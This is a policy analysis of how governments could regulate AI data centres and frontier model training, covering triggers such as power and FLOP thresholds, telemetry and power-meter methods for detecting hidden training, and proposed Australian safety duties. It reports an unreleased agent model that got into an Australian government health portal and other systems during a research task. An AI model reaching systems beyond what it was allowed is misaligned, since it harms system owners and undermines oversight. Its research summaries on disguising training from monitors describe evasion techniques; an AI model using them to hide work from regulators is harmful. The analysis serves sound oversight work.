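The bill defines an AI data centre in two ways. A site counts if a company uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it is built either to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid. This physical test is useful because an inspector can apply it before anyone installs a chip, and a company cannot avoid it by describing the building as ordinary cloud storage. But some scientific supercomputers would probably meet it too, even if they were not used for AI.

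The moratorium is an indirect safety measure. Developers could continue training in existing buildings with their existing equipment, though the ban on upgrades would limit how fast they could expand. The bill also requires approval before release, so it would not cover models used only internally or theft of the weights during training. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site, but none of the 11 required items, which range from cooling chemicals to wages, concerns the models trained there.

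Supporters could reply that the moratorium is meant to put pressure on Congress. An industry that cannot build has a strong reason to want a safety law, and a construction ban is far easier to enforce than a limit on training. But the moratorium also blocks projects that pose no AI danger, and lifting it requires meeting so many conditions that it might stay in place even if Congress passed a good safety law.

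The bill would also stop exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Australia might therefore have to introduce its own approval system for AI products to keep receiving American chips.

Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of current and incoming House members then called for it to pass. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator, also wanted his colleagues to act on data centres, including through a moratorium, before they lost their majority. He had earlier co-sponsored a bill requiring data centres to have their own power source. But Trump has pushed for expansion and could veto a moratorium. Overriding him would take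 two-thirds of both houses. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January.

### Planning and Growth Zones in the United Kingdom

Britain now lets large data centres bypass local planning authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026) explains that since January 2026 developers in England have been able to apply to have a data centre treated as a nationally significant infrastructure project. A government minister then decides the application. In June it was still unclear how large a data centre must be to count as "nationally significant", because the government had not issued its planned policy statement.

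A minister can call on AI specialists, unlike the rural council at Western Downs, but is still making a planning decision. Osborne Clarke's lawyers discuss energy, water, carbon and local consultation. The first proposal on the new route, a £2 billion data centre at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, is controversial because it could run on gas. English planning policy also limits conditions to matters relevant to planning, such as traffic, which probably rules out a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

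In AI Growth Zones, the UK government promises quicker planning consent and grid connections. It has designated zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Wales and Scotland. Applicants must show, among other things, that their site will have access to 500 MW of power by 2030. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke point out that this requirement is circular, since many developers need the benefits of a zone to get that much power.

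The zones give the British government a better opportunity to regulate training than planning consent does. It has promised data centres in the zones cheaper electricity from April 2027, subject to legislation. A planning permit is hard to revoke after construction, but a government can stop a discount if a company breaks the conditions. Those conditions could include sharing test results or securing model weights. But the government seems to be using the discount to attract data centres, and a developer that found the conditions too demanding could pay the normal price or build elsewhere.

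### Funding and planned laws in the European Union

In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which it described as sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips for training very large models. That is about the size at which the 2023 US order would have required a report. The EU could make its money conditional on security, access for European companies or cooperation with safety tests, as the Biden administration planned to do with land. Any such conditions would bind only the companies that took the money. The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on developers, regardless of funding or where the training takes place.

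The Commission has also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission outlined it in April 2025, the Act's main aim was to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which suggests a law to encourage construction. The proposal was due on 3 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law, so it could still change considerably.

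A package on energy efficiency, due on the same day, would have introduced EU-wide ratings for data centres from August 2027, along with sustainability labels and minimum performance standards. The Commission put it on hold after companies complained that it would damage European competitiveness. Companies got this package delayed even though efficiency is relatively easy to measure and often saves money, so they would probably fight harder against a condition on training.

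Local opposition can still stop a data centre. In the Netherlands, residents and farmers successfully challenged a large one over environmental damage and its nitrogen permit. The danger posed by a model trained there would probably not have been a legal ground for objection.

### How new would Australia's rules be?

The table lists the main instruments and the layer each one reaches. Australia's planned law is in the last row.

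| Instrument | Trigger | Party bound | Layer reached | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2023 order: clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre, with links over 100 gigabits a second | Whoever holds the cluster | Compute provider | Revoked January 2025 |
| US 2023 order: models | Training run over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Developer | Workload | Revoked January 2025 |
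| US 2024 proposed rule | Same run size; clusters with links over 300 gigabits a second | US companies, including foreign branches, and anyone in the US | Compute provider and workload | Never finalised |
| US January 2025 land order | Lease of federal land for a frontier AI data centre | Companies that own or operate the site | All three | Revoked July 2025 |
| US July 2025 permitting order | Over 100 MW of new AI load, among other routes | Federal agencies | Building | In force |
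| US federal moratorium bill | AI use at scale, or over 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled equipment | Anyone building or upgrading a site | Building, with release from the ban tied to product approval | Not passed |
| New York order | 50 MW or more, with exemptions by use | Applicants for state environmental permits | Building | In force since July 2026 |
| UK national planning route | "National significance"; size unclear in June | Applicant | Building | Open since January 2026 |
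| UK AI Growth Zones | Access to 500 MW by 2030, among other criteria | Companies seeking the benefits | Building | Zones designated; electricity discount due April 2027 |
| EU gigafactory funding | Acceptance of public money | Funded companies | Depends on the funding terms | Announced February 2025 |
| EU energy-efficiency package | Operation of a data centre in the EU | Operator | Building | On hold in June 2026 |
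| Australian AI standards | Not yet settled | Operators, compute providers and developers | All three | Legislation planned for early 2027 |

The United States required information about frontier training through its 2024 survey, and Biden's land order combined power, security, model evaluation and local access to computing in one package. Australia would not be the first country to do either.

Two parts of the Australian plan look new compared with these three jurisdictions. Australia would put its conditions on training into a statute on large data centres and apply them on private land, whereas the American conditions depended on an executive order and a government lease. Australia also wants companies that train there to support writers, musicians and artists, and Biden's order included no similar lease term.

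Until Parliament passes the law, Australia is relying on agreements rather than legal duties. Boulougouris and colleagues report that the government is implementing its March expectations through memorandums of understanding, and that Anthropic signed the first on 1 April 2026. As with the American leases, companies choose whether to sign, but the leases would have given the government a landlord's rights if a tenant broke its promises. If Australia wanted enforceable conditions before the law is ready, it could offer Commonwealth land or long-term government contracts on terms similar to those of the leases.

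## How would a regulator know that a facility is training a frontier model?

Officials can enforce conditions on frontier training, whether in a lease or a statute, only if they can tell that the training is happening. The law needs a trigger, meaning a measurable fact that brings a duty into force, and the regulator needs a way to check what companies report about it. The triggers that are easiest to check from outside a building are poor indicators of what its chips are doing.

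### Five possible triggers

The simplest trigger is the site's electrical power, because a grid connection has a known capacity and is hard to hide. A New South Wales bill covers any facility with a grid connection of 5 MW or more, as PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* reports. The state has also proposed separate network rules for data centres of 15 MW or more, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth. *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) reports that the federal proposal in the September consultation would exempt sites under 30 MW, set baseline energy and water requirements for those between 30 and 100 MW, and impose heavier duties above 100 MW or on a portfolio of sites totalling 150 MW. The federal figures come from a single news report, and Clayton Utz expected the consultation to settle the final ones.

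Power thresholds suit rules about electricity and water, but they don't identify which sites are training frontier models, because a 100 MW site could instead be streaming films or answering chatbot requests.

Installed computing capacity, the number of operations the chips could perform each second, is a closer indicator. The 2023 US order set its threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, lists much lower thresholds. One proposal would require monitoring or licensing from 10¹⁸ operations a second, another from 10¹⁷, and a third from 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A 10¹⁷ threshold is only about a hundred H100s, so many university laboratories would need a licence. A regulator also couldn't tell from capacity whether the chips were training a model or running one.

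Most laws aimed at frontier models therefore use the total FLOP of the training run. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has additional obligations. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning, according to a comparison on Mondaq, a legal news site. New York's threshold is also 10²⁶, as was the revoked US order's. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law closely into line with California's, according to the privacy association IAPP.

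A single compute threshold gives companies certainty. An article from the law firm Cravath argues that a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers too unsure of their legal position, though it also warns legislators to choose the metric carefully. A threshold can also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites advice to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations and review it periodically. The European Commission can change the threshold without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

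The weakness of a FLOP threshold is that it relies on a total known mainly to the developer. A run also crosses the threshold partway through, so any duty that applies from the first day must depend on how much compute the developer plans to use.

Model capability is the measure closest to what worries governments, and the US land order of January 2025 used it to define a frontier data centre. But nobody can test a model's capabilities until most of its training is over. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a compromise that uses the amount of training computation as evidence of capability.

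The last option is to go by the developer's size. California's main duties apply to companies with more than US$500 million in annual revenue, while New York's original bill set a threshold of US$100 million in computing spending. Accountants can check both figures without visiting a data centre. Revenue alone would miss a new company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies may currently meet the state laws' revenue and computing thresholds.

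### Converting megawatts into FLOP

Suppose a site draws 100 MW, and each chip uses 1.4 kW including its share of the cooling. The site holds about 71,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, the site performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. The run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days and 10²⁶ in about 40.

Those figures roughly fit the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. A chip from its later Blackwell generation can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same precision, and uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The same site could power only 50,000 of these chips, but they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days.

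| Site power | 10²⁵ FLOP, older chips | 10²⁶ FLOP, older chips | 10²⁵ FLOP, newer chips | 10²⁶ FLOP, newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 16 days | 162 days | 9 days | 93 days |
| 30 MW | 14 days | 135 days | 8 days | 77 days |
| 50 MW | 8 days | 81 days | 5 days | 46 days |
| 100 MW | 4 days | 41 days | 2 days | 23 days |

A site just under 30 MW, which Australia's proposed tiers would exempt, could therefore complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 11 weeks. Western Downs, with 1.44 GW for its computers, could do it in under two days. The upgrade also raises the 100 MW site's theoretical capacity from 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.25 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which would have put it over the 2023 US threshold for clusters with no change in its power supply.

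The same 100 MW could be divided among four sites of 25 MW, each with about 18,000 of the older chips. If the links between them were fast enough, the four sites together would still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days. Each site would be at half of New York's 50 MW threshold and below Australia's proposed 30 MW. Their combined 100 MW would also be below the proposed portfolio limit of 150 MW, and if four different companies owned the sites, their power would not be added together.

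The link speed needed between sites depends on how often they exchange results. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. Exchanging that every second would require 16,000 gigabits a second, but exchanging it every ten minutes would require only about 27, well below the 100 and 300 gigabits a second in the two US definitions of a cluster. Researchers have trained much smaller models with infrequent exchanges, though those models usually learned somewhat less well, and the effect on a frontier model is less certain. Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023, across several data centres, so even then the largest runs were not always confined to one building.

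A better rule would count the whole training run, wherever its chips are, and require the developer to report the total. The regulator could still use site power to decide where to look. Information Age puts Australia's total data-centre capacity at around 1.6 GW, enough for at most 53 sites of 30 MW, and an agency could visit them all. That will become harder if the industry grows as planned. According to state government emails reported by ABC News, Anthropic hoped to place up to 5 GW of training capacity in New South Wales alone.

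### What the companies already know

The cheapest way for a regulator to find out is through a declaration from the developer, which knows the number of chips, the length of the run and the plans for the next one. A declaration can cover everything the regulator wants to know, but its accuracy depends on the developer's honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined the existing regimes and concluded that none had an independent technical way to check either that reported computing was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

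Declarations still have some value. Hundreds of a large developer's employees know about a frontier run, as do suppliers and auditors, and a false statement to a regulator can be a crime. Declarations work less well for a company that nobody is watching.

Know-your-customer rules place duties on a second company, the compute provider. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The cloud companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer used their chips to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order a year later. The revocation removed the legal basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which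 rested on a separate order that Trump had signed at the end of his first term.

A regulator can use identity checks to learn who is renting chips, but not much about how the chips are used, and a customer can conceal its identity by using a shell company. At a site like Western Downs, the checks might add nothing, since everyone knows who the tenant is and the tenant may own the chips. They are more useful for finding unknown customers who rent large amounts of computing power from several providers.

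Providers' billing records, which Heim and colleagues would use to account for each customer's computing, are more informative. On the older chips in the example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% use and 28 million at their theoretical maximum. A provider could therefore be sure, without opening the customer's files, that a customer who had used 20 million chip-hours had not completed such a run on its chips. It would have to set a lower limit for newer chips, or for lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster.

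Above the limit, the records are ambiguous because a company running a popular chatbot can use as many chip-hours as one training a frontier model. Each provider's records also cover only that provider, so a developer could divide its run among three providers and none would see enough to report. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this compute structuring and cite earlier research arguing that it is detectable if each provider can reliably tell training from other work. Someone, probably a government agency, would still have to add up the providers' totals, and would then hold a detailed record of how much computing each AI company buys.

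### Recognising training by its use of power

Training and inference use electricity differently. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Requests to a finished model arrive at random, and the power use of the chips that serve them is not synchronized.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power supply spare, because peaks in power use coincided, while inference left about 21%. Researchers have since tried to use such differences to detect training, with sensors inside the chip, on its power cable and at the supply to the whole building.

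Rahman and Tajdari ran about 1,400 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They used these readings to train software to recognise which jobs were training, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It also wrongly flagged other work as training about 3% of the time, so on a site with 50,000 chips running only inference, about 1,500 might be flagged at any moment. A regulator would have to look for large groups of chips that stayed flagged for days.

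They then spent five rounds designing ways to disguise training and improving the software in response. The software's accuracy averaged about 95% against disguises it had not seen before, excluding those designed with full knowledge of how it worked. Its detection rate for those disguises was between 43% and 87%. Disguised jobs that used several chips were easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for frontier training, which uses thousands of chips, but the largest tests used eight.

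The readings reveal nothing about the customer's data, code or weights. But the operator controls the software that reports them, so it could replay readings from an innocent job while running a secret one.

A sensor owned by the regulator avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

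They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when the disguise was new to it. The fourth, which mixed long stretches of inference with small updates to only a fraction of the model's parameters, was detected between 48% and 88% of the time. That rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip in power as the chip updates the weights.

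Fitting probes to tens of thousands of chips would be a large job, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need continuous access to the site. The regulator would also have to protect its recordings, because a probe fast enough to be a good detector might also be a good tool for spying. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips, such as power use and magnetic fields, to work out a model's design and even recover its weights.

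A meter on the building's electricity supply is much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software to find the training rhythm in such a meter's readings. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts. All the chips wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link slows the whole run. A test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% once the rhythm drifted by up to a few tenths of a cycle per second.

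Their solution borrows a method that engineers developed to track submarines by sound. The software divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on a strong frequency, and deducts points whenever the path jumps to a different one. Training scores well because it produces a strong frequency that changes slowly, while inference produces scattered noise in which even the best path scores badly. The software reports training if the score is higher than 99% of inference recordings would get.

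In simulations, the software caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested combining the evidence over a day. Of the eight disguises they tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step regularly beat the software, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

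That disguise also increases the computing needed to train an equally good model, by 93% to 267% in small-scale tests. If the increase were the same for a frontier model, the 40-day run at the 100 MW site would take between 78 and 149 days. A company racing its competitors would not want that delay, but a government with a secret programme might accept it.

All the power readings in this research came from a computer model of a data centre, so the accuracy figures need testing at a real one. The meter must also take at least two readings a second, so ordinary electricity billing data would be useless. Batteries are a greater difficulty, because one large enough to smooth the site's power use completely would erase the signal. Operators have legitimate reasons to install such a battery, since rapid swings in demand are bad for the grid, and Australia's energy requirements might encourage them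 to do so. The government could avoid the conflict by requiring a meter between the battery and the chips as well as one at the grid connection.

All three tests detect training of any kind, but none measures a run's total FLOP. They would be most useful at a site that claims to do only inference. A developer at Western Downs would probably be open about training there. The regulator would then need to know the size of the run, and chip-hours are better evidence of that than the pattern of power use.

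### Inspections and reports from the chips

An auditor with access to the developer's systems can compare its declaration with job logs, chip purchases and electricity bills. This access could answer almost any question about a run, but it also reveals the most about the developer, including its code, data and commercial plans. Illinois is the first US state to require third-party audits under an AI safety law, according to KPMG. An auditor still needs to see the right records, and a developer that wanted to hide a run would keep it out of the logs.

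In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory, and that developers keep records of each training run. An inspector could then retrieve a snapshot and ask the developer to prove which run had produced it. Snapshots from a secret run would not match any of the declared runs.

The inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run had used 10% of a site's chips, a random check of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the inspector knows about all the chips, so Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the supply chain. The plan would exempt consumer devices and keep models and data confidential. But it is still a design with unsolved technical problems, including how a developer can prove that a particular run produced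 particular weights.

Newer proposals would have the chip report less. Rahman and Tajdari say that before a regulator could trust their method at a site whose operator might cheat, the chip would have to protect its readings from tampering and sign them with a secret key, so that nobody could substitute old ones. It would also have to verify that the monitoring software was genuine. With these features, an accurate classifier's results would be reliable evidence and would still reveal little about the customer. It is unclear whether chip makers can build the features securely enough, and the features would not help with the many chips already installed.

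### Training that looks like something else

Every method so far works best on a long training run in which thousands of chips update the model's weights in sync, but developers now do much of their training in other ways.

The main training run may account for only part of a frontier model's abilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a model with frontier abilities while staying under a FLOP threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model after its first training, and giving the finished model more computing power each time it answers (inference). By the paper's account, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The second model would be far below both the EU and Californian thresholds, and none of the laws the paper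 compares imposes duties on inference.

California deals with part of the problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* goes further by setting a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the main run, a tenth of its limit for the main run. A limit that low would require much more monitoring, because a 25 MW site with the older chips could reach it in about four hours.

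The other difficulty is training that consists mostly of inference. In some forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights using the best ones. Rahman and Tajdari note that working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computing as producing an answer. Learning from an attempt therefore takes about three times as much computing as making it. If the model makes ten attempts and learns from one, about 77% of the computing is inference. The chips that make the attempts may also be in a different building from those that adjust the weights.

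A developer using reinforcement learning could go unnoticed without trying to hide anything, because the method mixes training with inference, like one of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested. That disguise combined each unit of training with between two and twenty units of inference. Their software initially missed about half of the jobs of this general type, but caught at least 87% after they trained it on other disguises. Kimpson and colleagues did not test training without a common rhythm, so their results don't show whether a building's meter would detect it.

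Australia's legislation will have to specify which computing counts towards the threshold. If it counts only the computing that adjusts the weights, a developer could use most of its computing to generate attempts and stay under the threshold. Counting all the computing that went into producing the model, including failed attempts, would give a better guide to the size of the project. Developers could calculate that total from their job records, and a regulator could compare it with the chip-hours on their providers' bills.

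## What safety requirements could attach to the model being trained?

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that provides figures on the country's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending, and it was working as an agent, meaning that it could browse the web and run code. The incident seems to have done little damage, but it shaped Australia's plans for frontier developers. It is also a good test of any safety rule meant for models still in training.

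### What the model reached, and who knew when

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

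OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and is now public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The agent also got into three other systems that month, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

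OpenAI said in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company explained that the model was for internal use only and did not have the safeguards of its public products. A law that applied only from a model's release would not have covered the incident.

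OpenAI told the government about the breach 83 days after it happened, and apparently did not know about it for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the government 29 days later, using an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia checks that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours after it was sent. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute were told nine days after the email arrived.

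A reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day deadline would have cut the delay by 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because both deadlines start at discovery. To shorten that period, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during training.

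### What the rapid review recommended

The government commissioned a review in September, which PM&C ran with the security and technology agencies involved. PM&C found that OpenAI had engaged constructively since the disclosure, but that the timing and method of the disclosure were inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were well tested but not designed to recognise an incident in which a company's own model had gained access without the company intending it.

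Some of the review's 18 recommendations are about cooperation, such as staff exchanges with frontier developers. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents. This covers more than a duty to report breaches would, because a model can misbehave without breaking into a computer system.

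Bot Mutiny quotes two further recommendations that could conflict. Recommendation 4 suggests protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what companies tell it about cyber incidents. Recommendation 8 is that officials consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and an offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harmful conduct by its model. A company worried about prosecution would have a reason not to search billions of old training runs for incidents.

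The law could limit this conflict by barring prosecutors from using a company's report as evidence against it if the company reported the incident promptly. Prosecutors could still bring a case using evidence they found elsewhere, and concealing an incident would itself be an offence. The law would also need to define harm. The June model entered a system without permission but exposed no personal data, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that was "harmful conduct".

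Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June incident.

### The six duties, before a model is released

The duties announced on 10 November would apply to all frontier companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), so they would not depend on where a company trains its models. OpenAI's data centre near Sydney is still under construction, so the June model was almost certainly running abroad. A rule that applied only to data centres in Australia would not have covered it, but the announced duties would apply to OpenAI because it operates in Australia.

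Reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the new laws, and he did not answer directly. The answer depends on how Parliament defines each duty. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) gives the full list of duties, but the list is brief, and most of them could apply to a model in training either strictly or hardly at all.

**Security controls across development and deployment** include protecting the weights from theft, but June's problem was that the model got into other people's systems. Before release, a developer could let agents practise on copies of websites instead of real ones, restrict which addresses they can contact, and have software stop an agent that starts probing a site. These controls have to be outside the model, because developers often need to test it without the safeguards built into a public product.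 An inspector could check the network settings and the results of staff attempts to get an agent past them. The developer should also be able to show how quickly someone looks at an alert, because a log left unread for 54 days is poor evidence of control.

**Management of serious model risks.** Before a training run, a developer can use smaller models to estimate what the new model is likely to be able to do, and decide which test results would make it pause. It can then test checkpoints during the run. The best evidence that it managed the risks is a risk assessment dated before the test results, together with a record of who decided to continue and why. A developer that writes down its limits only after seeing the results can set them just above whatever the model scored. "Serious" is hard to define. The June incident had minor effects, but a model that gets around a website's blocks to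 finish a research task might do the same at a hospital or a power company. The law should therefore count what an incident reveals about a model as well as the damage it did.

**Independent evaluation.** Marles said independent assessment of AI models was important, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The announced duty is to permit such assessment, and the government has not said when it would happen or what would follow from a bad result. An evaluation just before release would come too late for an incident during training, so the evaluator should also test checkpoints. The evaluator could do this on the developer's computers so that the weights never leave them. It should send its report straight to the regulator and state how much time and access it had, since an evaluator learns much less from a week with a public chatbot than from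 a month with a version that has no safeguards. It should also read a sample of logs from ordinary training, because the June agent was doing routine research, which a test designed to look for hacking might not have included.

**Fast incident reporting.** White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants incidents reported "immediately". The law would have to define an incident. If one training run in a million involved an agent trying something it shouldn't, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports, most of them trivial. A sensible rule might require a prompt notice whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, and a periodic summary of failed attempts. The regulator could check compliance by comparing the company's internal incident log with the notices it had received.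 The government also has to be ready to receive notices. In September, a phone number that someone answered at night would have saved more than a day.

**Published safety and security frameworks.** In a framework, a developer explains how it manages risk, who is responsible and when it would stop. A framework that starts at release would not cover the period when the June incident happened, so the law should require it to cover training and internal use. A regulator can easily check whether a framework has been published, but would also need to compare it with internal records to check that the developer follows it. Developers that write their own rules can make them easy to meet, though critics can compare published rules with those of competitors.

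**Compliance with updated standards.** A frontier training run can last months, so a new standard might take effect partway through. New rules on reporting or testing could apply immediately because they don't require changing the model. Rules on preparing training data could reasonably wait until the next run. Parliament could let the regulator write the detailed standards as legislative instruments, which either house can normally disallow. This is much faster than amending a statute, but it would let a future minister weaken the standards more quietly. Developers could show compliance by keeping a dated record of what each new standard required and what they changed in response.

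The proposed regulator would enforce all six duties with "significant" penalties, but EconoTimes notes that the government has given no amounts and no estimate of what compliance would cost. The regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests AI systems, shares findings about their risks and advises other regulators, according to *Keep Australians safe* by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This division makes sense because developers will be more willing to cooperate informally with the Institute if another body issues the fines. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by So, said the company would work with the government to draft the legislation.

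### What Europe, California and New York require

Australia could base these duties on laws elsewhere. The EU and California already regulate frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training. However, the Act's duties are aimed at models that companies put on the EU market, so a model used only inside a company can fall outside them.

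A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply. It has them write a safety framework, report on each model's risks before release, and generally use independent evaluators. It also turns "without undue delay" into actual deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
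- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when it releases a new model. The law also covers some of the period before release, because the framework must address risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's amended law is similar, but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

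| Law | Trigger | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Early notification, but the duties are aimed at models on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties also need revenue over US$500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | US$1 million per violation | Framework and regular risk summaries |
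| New York RAISE Act | Closely follows California's | 72 hours | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations | Closely follows California's |
| Australia's planned duties | Frontier companies operating in Australia; no figure yet | "Rapid" | "Significant"; no figure yet | Security controls cover development; the rest is unsettled |

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, or 3%, in the EU. California's maximum is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company subject to its main duties, so Walsh's complaint about fines applies much more to California than to Europe. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will impose fines near the maximum.

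Probably none of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident, even if all had been in force in June. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic event. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is similar. The code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches comes closest, but OpenAI described the model as internal-only, which makes it a borderline case at best under the EU's law.

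In any case, the reports would have gone to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or New York. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell a foreign government that a model has been inside its systems. If Australia wants to hear about such incidents directly, it needs its own reporting rule that applies even if the incident hasn't caused a disaster.

### A power to stop training

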